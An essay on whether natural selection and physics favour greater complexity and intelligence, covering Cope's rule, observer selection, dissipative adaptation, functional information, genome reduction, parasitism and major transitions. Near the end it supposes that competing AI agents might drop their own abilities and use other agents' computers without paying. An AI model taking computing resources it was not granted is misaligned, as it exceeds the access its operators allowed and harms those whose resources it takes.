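Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Cope’s rule in the evolution of marine animals*, tested the rule on 17,208 genera spanning 542 million years. Average body volume rose 150-fold, equivalent to an animal becoming a little over five times as long. The largest volume rose more than 100,000-fold, and the smallest fell by less than a factor of ten. According to Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* (2015), the researchers also simulated the history of each major group, starting from its smaller species.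 When size changed at random and had no effect on survival, neither the average nor the maximum rose as much as in the fossils.

So the trend was not passive, but most lineages were not steadily growing larger either. Instead, classes of animals that were already large early on produced more new genera than classes of small ones, a pattern called clade sorting. The researchers suspect that large animals had advantages, such as moving faster, burrowing deeper or catching bigger prey, but Jonathan Payne, one of the team, said they did not completely understand why the large classes diversified more. *Endless forms most stupid, icky, and small* points out that the data leave out many of the tiniest animals.

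Elsewhere the rule often fails. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* found no overall trend in turtles, and reports that such trends seem rare among vertebrates other than mammals and pterosaurs. The floor explanation does not always fit either. *Cope's Rule in a modular organism* examines cheilostomes, sea animals that live in colonies of small units. The earliest known species had larger units than the average over the next 150 million years, so the group did not begin at a minimum size.

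An animal can grow larger without becoming more complex, by adding more cells of the kinds it already has. But the research on size still offers a lesson about how to test for a trend in complexity. If Heim and colleagues had checked only whether the minimum size rose, they would have found no sign that the trend was anything but passive.

### The zero-force law

McShea and the philosopher Robert Brandon have proposed that complexity tends to rise even without selection. Under their zero-force evolutionary law, as Li and colleagues state it, average complexity tends to increase over time when nothing drives or constrains it. Parts that start out alike collect different accidental changes, so they become less alike. The same can happen to duplicate copies of a gene.

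If two vertebrae start at the same length and each becomes one unit longer or shorter at random at each of 50 steps, they will end up differing by about 8 units on average, even though neither tends to grow. If complexity is the degree of difference between parts, the spine has become more complex. This tendency of parts to diverge would apply to every lineage, so the resulting trend would count as driven even though selection had no part in it.

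The strength of the tendency depends on how one measures the difference. Once the two vertebrae differ by several units, their next changes are as likely to bring them closer together as to move them further apart. The average gap grows because a gap cannot be smaller than zero, a lower limit like the one Gould described, so by this measure the law is strongest among parts that are still alike. If one squares the gap, as in calculating a variance, its expected value rises by the same amount at every step, however different the parts already are.

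A more practical objection is that selection seldom lets parts vary freely. An animal with left and right legs of unequal length would limp, so selection would keep them equal. Li and colleagues accept that selection can work with the law or against it. That makes the law compatible with almost any fossil pattern, because if complexity fails to rise, a defender can say that selection prevented it. Jones and colleagues used a steady upward trend to represent the law, among other possible causes, and this model fitted the history of the mammal spine worse than any of their others. This is evidence that the tendency of parts to drift apart was not the main influence on that spine, but it does not show that the tendency was absent. Testing that would require rerunning history without selection, which researchers can do only in simulations such as the artificial world Polyworld.

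Even if the law is true, it gives little reason for optimism, because it predicts differences between parts whether or not those differences are useful. Jones and colleagues measured separately how complex a spine was and how well it was organised, because they thought a working body needs both.

### What observers would see anyway

All this evidence comes from a single planet that produced observers, so it is open to Bostrom's objection that we would find a history of rising complexity in our past even if such histories were rare. Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence* what evidence about intelligence remains informative despite this selection effect.

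They compare two hypotheses. Under the first, human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life. Under the second, it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one such planet in 10<sup>1000</sup>. Whether our existence favours either hypothesis depends on an unsettled philosophical question, which they explain with a story about a coin.

God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. On the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, here the people in the rooms. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. On the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses with more observers. That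 makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn that you are in the first ten rooms, so the two effects cancel out.

If you reason as a random member of the class of evolved intelligent beings, your existence tells you nothing about how hard intelligence is to evolve, because every member comes from a planet where it evolved. The self-indication assumption, by contrast, strongly favours the hypothesis that intelligence evolves easily, since there would then be vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom note that some will find this objectionable, because it draws a sweeping conclusion about biology from almost no biological evidence. The assumption would also make you certain that infinitely many observers like you exist, if you started with any nonzero probability that they do.

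Without the self-indication assumption, the useful evidence is anything that observers could have evolved without. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of echolocation, which bats use to find prey by sound. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that echolocation evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with observers like us. Finding it on Earth makes the 100% hypothesis 100 times as likely as the 1% hypothesis, because humans could have evolved without it.

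By this standard, crustaceans and ammonoids are better evidence than mammals, because mammal history is partly our own. Adamowicz compares the separate branches of the crustacean tree to repeated runs of evolution. Crustacean limbs did not have to become more varied for humans to exist, so the selection effect does not explain why they did. The levelling off in the complexity of ammonoid sutures is useful evidence for the same reason.

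Some evidence suggests that intelligence also evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use separately from us. Crows and elephants are more closely related to us, but they also became intelligent independently. Animals that already have a nervous system therefore probably don't need extraordinary luck to evolve these abilities.

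No other living lineage has reached human-level intelligence, though humans might have prevented that by driving rivals to extinction. And the worm-like ancestor already had a nervous system, which Shulman and Bostrom say evolved only once on Earth. The origins of nervous systems, complex cells and life could each have been extremely unlikely even though they all happened here, because observers like us exist only on planets where they did.

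## Does physics favour more complex and more intelligent systems?

Verdon and Bayeslord argue from physics, so their case does not depend on whether Earth's history is unusual. They claim that matter continually driven by an energy source rearranges itself to capture more energy and turn more of it into heat. In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* they write that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which this happens. They treat evolution as a special case of this principle, because more copies of a living thing use more energy. In their account, intelligence helps living things find resources, and companies and markets do the same on a larger scale. They conclude that physics favours larger and smarter civilisations, whether or not their members are biological.

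### Dissipative adaptation

The argument is based partly on the idea of "dissipative adaptation", which Jeremy England developed as a physicist at MIT. To dissipate energy is to release it into the surroundings as heat. England began from a result that Gavin Crooks published in 1999. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, explains this result with a billiard table. A ball that rolls to a stop warms the cloth slightly. For the shot to run backwards, the cloth would have to return that heat as a well-aimed push, which physics permits but which never happens in practice. Crooks showed that a change is more likely than its exact reverse by a factor that grows exponentially with the heat the change releases.

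This compares a change only with its own reverse. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, wanted to compare two different outcomes. Suppose some driven matter could end up in state A or state B after a given time. In the version that Perunov, Marsland and England (2016) published in a physics journal, the odds depend on four differences between the two states:

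ln(P<sub>A</sub>/P<sub>B</sub>) = −ΔD + ΔR + ΔW − ΔF

P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the probabilities of the two outcomes, and each Δ is the value for A minus the value for B.

- D is the state's distance from equilibrium, the run-down condition that matter reaches if nothing drives it. States closer to equilibrium are more likely.
- R is the logarithm of the chance of going back to the start. It seems odd that an easily reversed outcome should be more likely, but a low barrier makes travel easier in both directions.
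- W is the average work that the matter absorbs from the energy source and dissipates on its way to the state.
- F is a penalty for unreliability, which grows as dissipation varies more from one path to another.

W is measured in units of thermal energy, the typical energy of random jostling at the surrounding temperature. If A and B differ only in that reaching A dissipates 3 units more on average, A is e<sup>3</sup> (about 20) times as likely as B. But F is roughly half the variance in dissipation, so the advantage disappears if the variance is also larger by 6 for A.

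Perunov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a particle in the middle of three hollows in a row, with equal barriers on either side. Left alone, it is as likely to hop left as right. An outside force then makes the left-hand hollow and the barrier in front of it rise and fall together. Most hops to the left happen when the barrier is low. The hollow is also low then, so the particle releases heat as it lands and would have to cross a full-height barrier to return. If the normal barrier is ten times the thermal energy, hops to the left are on average about 27 times as frequent as hops to the right.

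Nothing in the example copies itself, and Perunov and colleagues think the same tendency might help explain sand dunes, snowflakes and hurricanes. They also report a simulated chemical mixture that came to resonate at whatever frequency drove it. In *Quantum dissipative adaptation* (2021), the idea also held for a very simple quantum system, whose most "adapted" state was the one it reached after absorbing the most work.

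The effect is real in some systems, but how general it is remains in dispute, and *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022) calls the idea "still somewhat controversial". A path that absorbs work is more likely than its own reverse, but it need not be more likely than a different path from the same starting point. The Crooks relation settles only the first comparison, but Verdon and Bayeslord cite it as if it also settled the second. Perunov and colleagues themselves offer only a plausibility argument for expecting the effect in large, complicated systems.

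The formula also has no term for complexity or intelligence. The particle that hops left is no more complex than one that hops right. Perunov and colleagues say that their account and Darwin's become the same when the driven matter copies itself. In that case, physics adds no push towards intelligence beyond what natural selection already supplies.

### A living planet and a dead one

Mercury gets between 4.6 and 10.6 times as much sunlight per square metre as Earth, but its radius is only 0.38 of Earth's, so the total sunlight it receives ranges from about two thirds of Earth's to one and a half times as much. Like Earth, it turns nearly all the light it absorbs into heat and radiates that heat into space, but it does this without life. If the amount of energy a planet dissipates determined whether it has life, Mercury and Earth should be about equally likely to have it.

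*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* uses this comparison and makes the same point about a single tree. Leaves capture sunlight and store some of it as sugar, which the tree later burns, so the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, the light would warm the soil directly. Life can change the total heat a little, since a forest is darker than pale sand and absorbs more light, but black rock would do the same.

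The difference between the planets must come from the other terms, which cover the chemistry of rock, water and air, and whether that chemistry can lead to a living cell. Nobody can calculate those terms for a whole planet. To find out whether silicon-based life could arise on a world at 200 °C, someone would have to study silicon chemistry, and the formula would save them very little of that work. The essay accepts England's derivation and objects only to what people infer from it.

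Another difficulty is that W measures the energy dissipated on the way to a state, not the energy dissipated afterwards. A wine glass that resonates with a loud note absorbs a lot of energy until it shatters, and the shards barely resonate at all. High energy use in the past therefore does not guarantee that energy use will keep growing.

The result also holds only if the matter has parts that can be arranged in many ways, can shed heat into surroundings at a steady temperature, and has work done on it by something outside. A dish of bacteria meets these conditions if someone keeps it in a warm bath and shakes it regularly. So does Earth, with the Sun as the outside source of energy. The universe as a whole does not, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies energy. The formula therefore cannot show that the universe has a "will", or that its history leads to civilisations.

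Dissipation increases entropy, a measure of disorder. If the universe favoured whatever produced the most entropy, it would favour black holes over civilisations. Supermassive black holes account for more than 10<sup>20</sup> times as much entropy as all the stars. Throwing a bacterial colony's food into a black hole would produce far more entropy than letting the bacteria eat it and multiply.

Researchers are still trying to derive evolution from thermodynamics. *Evolution expresses the second law of thermodynamics in action*, published in October 2026, argues that Darwin's theory does not explain why matter organises itself into active agents. That may be a fair criticism when applied to the origin of life, but it is less relevant to AI agents because people have already built them.

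### A law of increasing functional information

A different proposal relies on selection instead of dissipation. *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems* (Wong, Cleland, Hazen and colleagues, 2023) suggests that physics is missing a law. The paper compares life with stars and minerals. The first stars contained mostly hydrogen and helium, and later ones produced more than 100 elements. About 20 minerals condensed around ageing stars, whereas Earth now has more than 5,900 known kinds. In each case, many parts combine in a vast number of ways, some process keeps generating new combinations, and some combinations last better than others.

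Wong and colleagues use "selection" much more broadly than Lewontin did. They count a mineral that resists decay as selected, and also a process, such as burning, that keeps itself going. They add a third kind, selection for the ability to invent new functions.

To measure the result, they use functional information, which the biologist Jack Szostak and others had introduced earlier. One chooses a function and a level of performance, then asks what fraction F of all possible arrangements does at least that well:

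functional information = −log<sub>2</sub> F

RNA has four letters, so a strand of ten letters has 4<sup>10</sup>, or 1,048,576, possible sequences. If exactly one of them can speed up some reaction by the required amount, it has 20 bits of functional information, because 2<sup>20</sup> is 1,048,576. If 1,024 of them can, each has 10 bits. If they all can, each has zero.

The proposed law is that functional information increases when many arrangements of a system undergo selection for a function. As stated, this is close to true by definition. If selection keeps replacing arrangements with ones that perform better, fewer and fewer possible arrangements perform as well as the current one, so functional information must rise.

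But functional information can rise while complexity falls. A parasitic worm might leave more offspring after evolving to lose its gut. If only one possible worm in a million would do as well, it has about 20 bits of functional information for reproduction, even though it has fewer kinds of parts than its ancestors. The number also depends on the function chosen, and an enzyme that scores highly for one reaction scores close to zero for most others. Wong and colleagues admit that nobody can calculate functional information for most systems of interest, because that would require knowing how well every possible arrangement works.

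The law's proposers say it is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics, the rule that total entropy does not fall, but may not follow from it. They also say evolution can stall when the environment stops changing or nothing generates new arrangements.

### Lynch's criticism

The evolutionary geneticist Michael Lynch attacked the proposal in *Complexity myths and the misappropriation of evolutionary theory* (2025), published in PNAS, where the proposal had also appeared. He accuses the researchers behind it, and the physicists and chemists behind a related idea called assembly theory, of ignoring a century of work on how evolution operates. He says they assume that natural selection constantly pushes life toward greater complexity, and that there is no evidence for this and plenty against it.

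The biologist Jerry Coyne quotes some of that evidence in *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary “laws”* (2025). Animals, plants and fungi grow more slowly than bacteria, and their machinery for building proteins is more complex but no faster or more accurate. Parasites, which make up a large fraction of all organisms, typically evolve simpler genomes, and animals have lost the ability to make many of the amino acids they need.

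Lynch explains complexity by genetic drift, the random change in how common each gene variant is. Drift is stronger in small populations, where it can overwhelm weak selection. Suppose an extra piece of cell machinery lowers fitness by one part in 100,000. Selection will almost certainly remove it from a population of 100 million, but in a population of 1,000 its survival depends almost entirely on chance, so some such additions will become permanent. Duplicate genes can accumulate the same way. Each copy loses a different part of the original function, and the organism then needs two genes to do what one did before.

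If Lynch is right, cells became more complex where selection was too weak to keep them simple, so fiercer competition would tend to reduce complexity, the opposite of what the optimists expect. His explanation resembles the zero-force law in that complexity can rise without being useful. But it covers genes and molecules, and doesn't show that eyes or brains arose without selection. Coyne agrees with most of the criticism but objects to Lynch's claim that only a few lineages have become more complex, since most multicellular organisms are more complex than their ancestors.

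Lynch also complains that the law lacks useful definitions of function and information. That is partly unfair, because the formula for functional information is exact. His stronger objection is to ask how anyone would calculate an organism's functional information from a count of its genes.

Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024) had already answered a similar critic, Meredith Root-Bernstein, who pointed out that simple organisms are everywhere. In *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, they say their law allows for this. They argue that some systems, such as atoms and minerals, seem to have a ceiling, and that bacteria look simpler than they are because biologists tend to view each cell in isolation from its community. They also maintain that functional information has clearly increased in the biosphere as a whole. Their reply addresses the existence of bacteria and parasites, but not Lynch's claim that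 drift, rather than selection for function, added the complexity. *Organizational Principles of Biological Systems*, a review from March 2026, still lists the proposal among the principles of biology and describes life as progressing towards greater integration.

### From "nature favours it" to "it is good"

Even if physics favoured intelligent civilisations, it would not follow that we should help them. David Hume pointed out that we cannot conclude what ought to be from facts alone, without some premise about what is good. Wong and colleagues respect this limit and deny having claimed any "objective moral value" for functional information.

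Cancer shows why the missing premise matters. *A new perspective on tumor progression* applies the idea of selection for function to tumours, where anything that helps the tumour persist, grow and become more malignant counts as a function. A reader commenting under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* imagines a doctor who won't treat a patient's cancer because it is the will of the universe that her nutrients return to the soil, which is reasoning we would not accept from a doctor.

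It is also strange to campaign for an inevitable outcome. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* remarks that someone who falls out of an aeroplane does not get to choose whether to obey gravity. If people can slow AI down, the physical tendency towards it is not overwhelming, and they need some other reason to go along with it.

Some accelerationists reply that values evolve. People get their values from their culture, cultures compete, and the values that survive are the ones that help their holders grow. In the long run, then, what people call good should come to match what nature favours. This might correctly predict which values will be common, but common values can be mistaken. If slave-owning empires had conquered every rival, most people might now approve of slavery, but it would be just as wrong.

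Verdon and Bayeslord also argue that if every species among our ancestors had feared being superseded, humans would never have existed. Since we value human lives, this gives us a reason to be glad about past changes, but not to expect that we would value whatever comes next.

In their better argument, they start from a value and use physics only to choose the means. They say that life and intelligence are precious, and that a civilisation that stands still will eventually fail, so it has to keep adapting and reach the energy beyond our solar system. One can accept all of that and still doubt that unsupervised competition is the way to do it. The Foundation for American Innovation's essay, which shares much of their outlook on physics, compares the arrival of advanced AI to a phase transition, like water freezing. It argues that even if such a change is inevitable, physics may permit many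 outcomes, some much better for people than others, and people acting together may still be able to influence which one they get.

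## When does competition favour simpler forms and parasites?

Natural selection can make things simpler as well as more complex. Sol Spiegelman's laboratory, whose test-tube RNA Lewontin used as an example of fitness, showed in 1967 how far simplification can go.

### Spiegelman's experiment

Qβ is a virus that infects bacteria. Its genes are made of RNA, which is copied by an enzyme called a replicase. In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman mixed this RNA with replicase and the building blocks of new RNA. After 20 minutes they moved about a twelfth of the mixture into a tube of fresh ingredients. They made 74 such transfers and gradually cut the interval to 5 minutes, so that only the molecules that were copied fastest could persist.

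Inside a bacterium, the virus needs genes for its protein coat and its replicase. In the tube it needed neither, because the experimenters supplied the replicase and the RNA didn't have to infect a cell. After the fourth transfer the RNA could no longer produce working viruses, and by the 74th it had lost 83% of its length. According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution*, the final molecule had none of its three original genes but still had the sequence that the replicase recognises.

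Suppose copying time is proportional to length. A molecule 17% as long as the original then doubles about six times (1/0.17 ≈ 5.9) in the time the original doubles once. Its numbers grow about 60-fold while the original's grow twofold, so its ratio to the original rises by a factor of about 30. Even if it started as one molecule in a million, it would be nearly as common as the original after four such periods.

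Mills and colleagues found that the last variant produced new copies 15 times as fast as the original. Its shorter length accounts for a factor of about six. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from faster assembly, probably because the variant worked better with the enzyme. Random fragments of the RNA cannot complete the copying process, so the variant was not just a broken piece of virus. Selection had made the molecule better at multiplying and removed its other functions.

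This is an extreme case, because the experimenters rewarded only speed and supplied everything else the molecules needed. But organisms can also live in surroundings that perform some of the functions they would otherwise have to perform themselves.

### Why parts disappear

Every part of an organism takes energy and materials to build and run. Selection keeps a part as long as its benefit outweighs the drain on these resources. If the surroundings or another organism start to supply what the part provided, the part only uses up resources, and a mutant without it does better.

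In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started growing 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* in separate flasks. *The Black Queen Hypothesis* (Morris, Lenski and Zinser, 2012) reports that all 12 populations independently lost the same small group of genes, and that this loss gave the bacteria an advantage of about 1% over their ancestor. The genes had let the bacteria feed on ribose, a sugar that the flasks did not contain.

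Losing DNA does not always help bacteria grow. In a *Salmonella* experiment described in *Copy-number changes in evolution*, a surprisingly high proportion of deletions made the bacteria grow faster. But when engineers cut many stretches out of the *E. coli* genome, the cells usually grow more slowly, though further evolution can restore their speed, according to *Experimental evolution for the recovery of growth loss due to genome reduction*. In a third bacterium, *Methylobacterium*, repeated gene losses were beneficial, but not because the genome was shorter. Selection seems to remove particular parts that have come to do more harm than good, and the length of the DNA may matter little.

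Organisms can also lose parts by chance, so a simpler descendant is not proof that competition favoured simplicity. In another *Salmonella* experiment, researchers restarted each population from a single cell every day, which greatly weakened selection. The bacteria lost many genes, and the losses were often harmful. Drift made these cells simpler, although Lynch argued that drift in small populations makes cells more complex. Drift itself favours neither outcome, so the result depends partly on whether mutations add or delete more DNA, and deletions seem to predominate in most genomes.

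### Shrinking genomes

Wolf and Koonin (2013), in *Genome reduction as the dominant mode of evolution*, argue that many lineages, perhaps most, spend far more time losing genes than gaining them. They reviewed studies that compare the genes of living species to estimate which genes their ancestors had. In their account, lineages gain genes in short bursts when major new groups appear, then lose them slowly over long periods.

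The lactic acid bacteria, which live on many animals and plants, descend from an ancestor with about 3,000 genes and now have about 1,300 to 1,800. The common ancestor of the archaea, single-celled organisms that resemble bacteria, probably had about 2,500 genes, more than most archaea have today. The archaea are stronger evidence because nearly all of them live independently, so living on a host cannot explain their loss of genes. Even animals and plants have lost about 20% of the genes that their single-celled ancestors probably had.

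Some of these reconstructions may exaggerate the losses. The simplest method assumes that each gene arose only once. If two distant species share a gene, the method assigns it to their common ancestor and counts its absence from their relatives as loss, even if one species actually acquired the gene from the other. The archaeal estimate is more reliable because its statistical method estimates the rates of gain and loss from the data. A larger study, *Macroevolutionary dynamics of gene family gain and loss along multicellular eukaryotic lineages* (Domazet-Lošo, Široki and colleagues, 2024), traced gene families along the lineages leading to 352 species with complex cells. In every lineage, the number of families peaked at a major evolutionary and ecological transition.

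Genomes shrink most in organisms that live inside hosts. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives in aphids, has a genome about a tenth the size of its relative *E. coli*'s, according to *Bacterial genome reductions*. *Evolution of small prokaryotic genomes* (Martínez-Cano et al., 2015) puts the minimum at about 140 genes for bacteria living inside other organisms and about 800 for free-living ones. The leprosy bacterium appears to be partway through this process. It carries more than 1,000 broken genes, many of them left over from when it lived in a less sheltered environment, according to *Interactions in the microbiome*.

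Animals can also go a long way in this direction. *Henneguya salminicola* is a microscopic relative of jellyfish that forms cysts in the muscles of salmon. Nearly all animals have mitochondria, parts of the cell that use oxygen to release energy and have their own small genome. *Henneguya* has no mitochondrial genome, according to *Apoptotic gene loss in Cnidaria is associated with transition to parasitism*. The paper also reports that its wider group, the Myxozoa, gradually lost many genes that control cell death. Biologists originally classified the Myxozoa as protists, a category made up mostly of single-celled organisms (Nesnidal, Helmkampf and colleagues, 2013, *Agent of Whirling Disease Meets Orphan Worm*). The group has nevertheless done well. Okamura and Gruhl (2020) estimate that it makes up about a fifth of the known species of cnidarians, which include jellyfish and corals.

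All of this is consistent with the most complex organisms becoming more complex. Suppose a lineage gains 1,000 genes in 10 million years, then loses two every million years for the next 190 million. It spends 95% of that time losing genes, but ends with 620 more than it started with. Wolf and Koonin count vertebrates among the lineages whose genomes grew over a long period. They also warn that the number of genes is a poor guide to how complex a body is, since the largest bacterial genomes have almost as many genes as a fly. Their evidence still weakens the claim that competition pushes most lineages toward greater complexity.

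### The Black Queen hypothesis

Some free-living organisms depend on their neighbours almost as parasites depend on hosts. *Prochlorococcus*, the most abundant photosynthetic microbe in the sea, lacks a gene that its relatives use to destroy hydrogen peroxide. Sunlight can produce enough peroxide in sterile seawater to kill a pure culture of *Prochlorococcus* within hours. It survives in the open ocean because other microbes break down the peroxide that enters their own cells, which lowers the concentration in the surrounding water.

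Morris and colleagues proposed the Black Queen hypothesis to explain such cases. The name comes from the card game Hearts, in which players try to avoid taking the queen of spades. Breaking down peroxide is like holding that card, because some microbes have to do it but each does better if others do. The hypothesis applies to functions that use up an organism's resources and are "leaky", meaning that an organism performing them for itself unavoidably benefits its neighbours.

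A mutant that has lost the function spreads if its saving, B, is larger than its cost, C:

B = (Q<sub>A</sub> − Q<sub>M</sub>)/Q<sub>A</sub>

C = (k<sub>M</sub> − k)/k<sub>M</sub>

Q<sub>A</sub> and Q<sub>M</sub> are the amounts of a scarce resource that the ancestor and the mutant need to build a cell. The community removes peroxide for the mutant at rate k, and the mutant needs a rate of k<sub>M</sub> to grow at full speed. This version of the cost assumes that the mutant grows in proportion to k and cannot survive alone.

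Without the gene, *Prochlorococcus* needs about 0.2% less iron per cell. If its neighbours remove peroxide at 99.9% of the rate it needs, the disadvantage is 0.1%, so it benefits from losing the gene. At 99%, the disadvantage is 1%, five times the saving. Morris and colleagues calculated that in iron-poor water, with enough protection from other microbes, even this small saving could let a single mutant's descendants make up 99% of the world's *Prochlorococcus* in less than 125 years.

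The mutant cannot take over completely if its only protector is its own ancestor. As the ancestor becomes rarer, peroxide builds up until the harm from lacking the gene equals the benefit, and the two types then coexist. But the mutant can drive its ancestor extinct if the protection comes from unrelated microbes that do not compete with it. A 2025 study, *Rival phytoplankton contribute to the cross protection of Prochlorococcus from oxidative stress*, suggests that some of the protection comes from competing photosynthetic microbes, although the original hypothesis was that other bacteria provided the protection.

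Neighbours do not always leak enough of a nutrient for an organism to benefit from no longer making it. In *Limits to the evolution of metabolic dependency in spatially structured microbial communities* (2026), individual *E. coli* mutants that could not make an amino acid outgrew normal cells only if the researchers added amino acids or if leakage from neighbours passed a threshold. When the mutants grew in clusters, they used up the little that leaked out, and the identical mutants around them could not make more.

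The resulting communities can look cooperative because many members cannot live without others. But *Ecological dependencies and the illusion of cooperation in microbial communities* points out that the helpers are passive and gain nothing from helping. A community may keep all its functions while most of its members become simpler, so whether complexity has fallen depends on whether it is measured in the individual members or in the whole community.

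### How common are parasites?

Parasitism, in which one organism takes what it needs from a host at the host's expense, has evolved many times. Weinstein and Kuris (2016), in *Independent origins of parasitism in Animalia*, counted at least 223 separate origins among animals, up from an earlier estimate of about 60 (cited in National Geographic, 2016). Adding other organisms with complex cells brings the number to several hundred. Poulin and Randhawa (2015) mention more than 100 in red algae alone, and think the switch to parasitism has probably happened more often than any other major change in how organisms live.

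Parasitism is far from universal, however. The branch of animals that includes vertebrates and starfish has produced almost no parasites. Weinstein and Kuris suggest one reason is that a parasite has to live in close association with its host as well as feed on it, and a general predator or filter feeder may not easily evolve to do both. Most origins of parasitism also led to few species, and the ten largest parasitic groups contain 90% of all described parasitic species.

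Estimates of the share of species that are parasites differ widely. *Homage to Linnaeus* (Dobson, Lafferty and colleagues, 2008) puts it at about 40% of known species and reports a similar share in salt marshes in California and Mexico. *Parasite Rates of Discovery, Global Species Richness and Host Specificity* (Costello) counts about 87,000 named species of animal parasites, about 5% of all named species.

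Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a parasite. Costello left out more than 100,000 species of parasitoids, mostly wasps whose young kill the animals they grow in, because he regards them as predators. Including them would roughly double his figure, to about 11%. He also left out insects that feed on plants without killing them, and says a broad enough definition would include many times more species.

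He also thinks local surveys overstate the share of parasites, because parasites are more widespread than their hosts. Suppose ten marshes each have 60 free-living species found nowhere else, and all ten share the same 40 parasites. Parasites make up 40% of the species in every marsh, but only 40 of the 640 species overall, or about 6%. This difference could reconcile his estimate with the marsh surveys, though not with the 40% that Dobson and colleagues give for known species worldwide. Nobody has a credible count of parasitic bacteria, viruses and single-celled organisms, so parasites' true share of all life is unknown. Even by the low estimate, parasitism is a common result of natural selection.

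Parasites cannot replace their hosts altogether, because they need something else to do the work they have given up. Spiegelman's RNA would have stopped multiplying if the experimenters had stopped supplying replicase. Larger and longer-lived hosts generally support more kinds of parasite, and vertebrates support more than invertebrates. An average mammal species has about two species of tapeworm, two of fluke and four of roundworm. So the spread of complex animals creates more opportunities for parasites, many of which are simpler than their free-living ancestors.

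### What parasites add

A parasite with a simple body can have a complicated life cycle. Many flukes, a kind of parasitic flatworm, multiply in a snail, move into a second animal and mature in a bird that eats that animal. Some parasites change their host's behaviour so that the next host is more likely to catch it. According to *A common origin of complex life cycles in parasitic flatworms*, the ancestors of flukes and tapeworms lived on the outside of vertebrates, and the extra hosts came later. Tapeworms therefore gained a stage in their life cycle, though they have no gut and absorb food through their skin.

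Minds can also become simpler. Dicyemids, tiny parasites of octopuses and their relatives, have reduced sense organs, although their larvae still use ancient receptor genes to find new hosts (*Gene expression profiles of dicyemid life-cycle stages may explain how dispersing larvae locate new hosts*). *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (2025) argues more generally that researchers should expect lineages to lose cognitive abilities as well as gain them.

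Parasites can also make their hosts more complex. Hasik, Ilvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Parasitism as a driver of host diversification*, credit parasites with the great variety of disease-resistance genes in plants and immune genes in vertebrates. Many biologists think sexual reproduction persists partly because it gives offspring new combinations of genes, which are harder for parasites to exploit. Whether parasites cause hosts to split into new species is less clear. Bacteria diversified faster in an experiment that exposed them to a wider range of viruses, but parasites do not seem to have caused the cichlid fish of Lake Victoria to split into new species.

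These defences support the claim that competition can increase complexity, but they are weaker evidence that it increases value. An immune system is worth having because parasites exist. An animal that spends energy fighting infection is not obviously better off than one that never faced infection, however intricate its defences.

### When to expect each outcome

Simplification is most likely where conditions are stable and something else reliably does what the lost part used to do. Wolf and Koonin associate genome reduction with specialisation in predictable environments, and bursts of gene gain with innovations that open up new ways of living. Changing conditions favour cells with backup pathways, which use up resources without benefit in a controlled laboratory.

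A new demand can prevent further simplification without adding many parts. Spiegelman's group repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, which slows RNA copying. After 25 transfers, the RNA had become more resistant through three small mutations. For complexity to grow, extra parts have to meet the new demand better than changes to existing parts would, and their benefit has to outweigh the burden they add. Dependence on others can sometimes help complexity grow. In the model in *The Constructive Black Queen hypothesis* (2024), conditions that favour gene loss can also make it easier for genes to evolve new functions, though not if the shared product takes very few resources to make.

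Parasites are likely to spread where hosts are common, hold useful resources and have weak defences. Defences use up resources, so a population that has met few parasites may have little protection when one arrives. The parasite's spread can then favour hosts with new defences, so a lineage that becomes simpler as a parasite may lead its hosts to become more complex.

AI agents that had to pay for their own computing power would face a similar trade-off. An agent that could buy translation or error-checking cheaply from other agents would gain by dropping its own, and one that could use other agents' computers without paying might do better still. If agents competed mainly on price or speed of copying, stripped-down agents would tend to win. Agents with a wider range of abilities would do better if their tasks kept changing, other agents were unreliable, and customers could tell when an ability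 was missing.

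## Does competition build larger cooperating wholes?

Organisms that depend on each other sometimes end up reproducing as a single unit. Animals descend from single-celled organisms, whose own cells descend from two kinds of microbe that once lived separately. Natural selection produced larger and more complex individuals in these cases, so the cases are some of the best evidence the optimists have.

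### The major transitions

In *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry traced much of life's growth in complexity to eight events. In most of these, formerly independent units came to reproduce only as parts of a larger unit. In the others, living things gained a new way of passing on information, such as language. Szathmáry, who later co-wrote *Evolvable AI*, shortened the list to seven in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (2015). He merged two early events and removed sex, partly because mating pairs do not reproduce as pairs. He added the origin of plastids, the parts of plant cells that capture sunlight, whose ancestors were free-living bacteria.

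West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, use a narrower definition. They count an event as a major transition only if units that could once reproduce alone can now do so only within a group, and if so little conflict remains that the group behaves like a single organism. The genetic code and language don't qualify because they changed how information is passed on but did not create a new unit for selection to act on (La, Grochau‐Wright and colleagues, 2025, *Translating Research on Evolutionary Transitions Into the Teaching of Hierarchical Complexity*). The table compares the lists, using the 1995 entries as given in *Early evolution without a tree of life*.

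| Event | 1995 list | Szathmáry, 2015 | West and colleagues, 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-copying molecules join up in compartments and chromosomes | Yes, as two events | Yes, as one | Yes, as one |
| Genetic code | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complex cells, with a nucleus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual reproduction | Yes | No | No |
| Plastids | No | Yes | Yes |
| Multicellular bodies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
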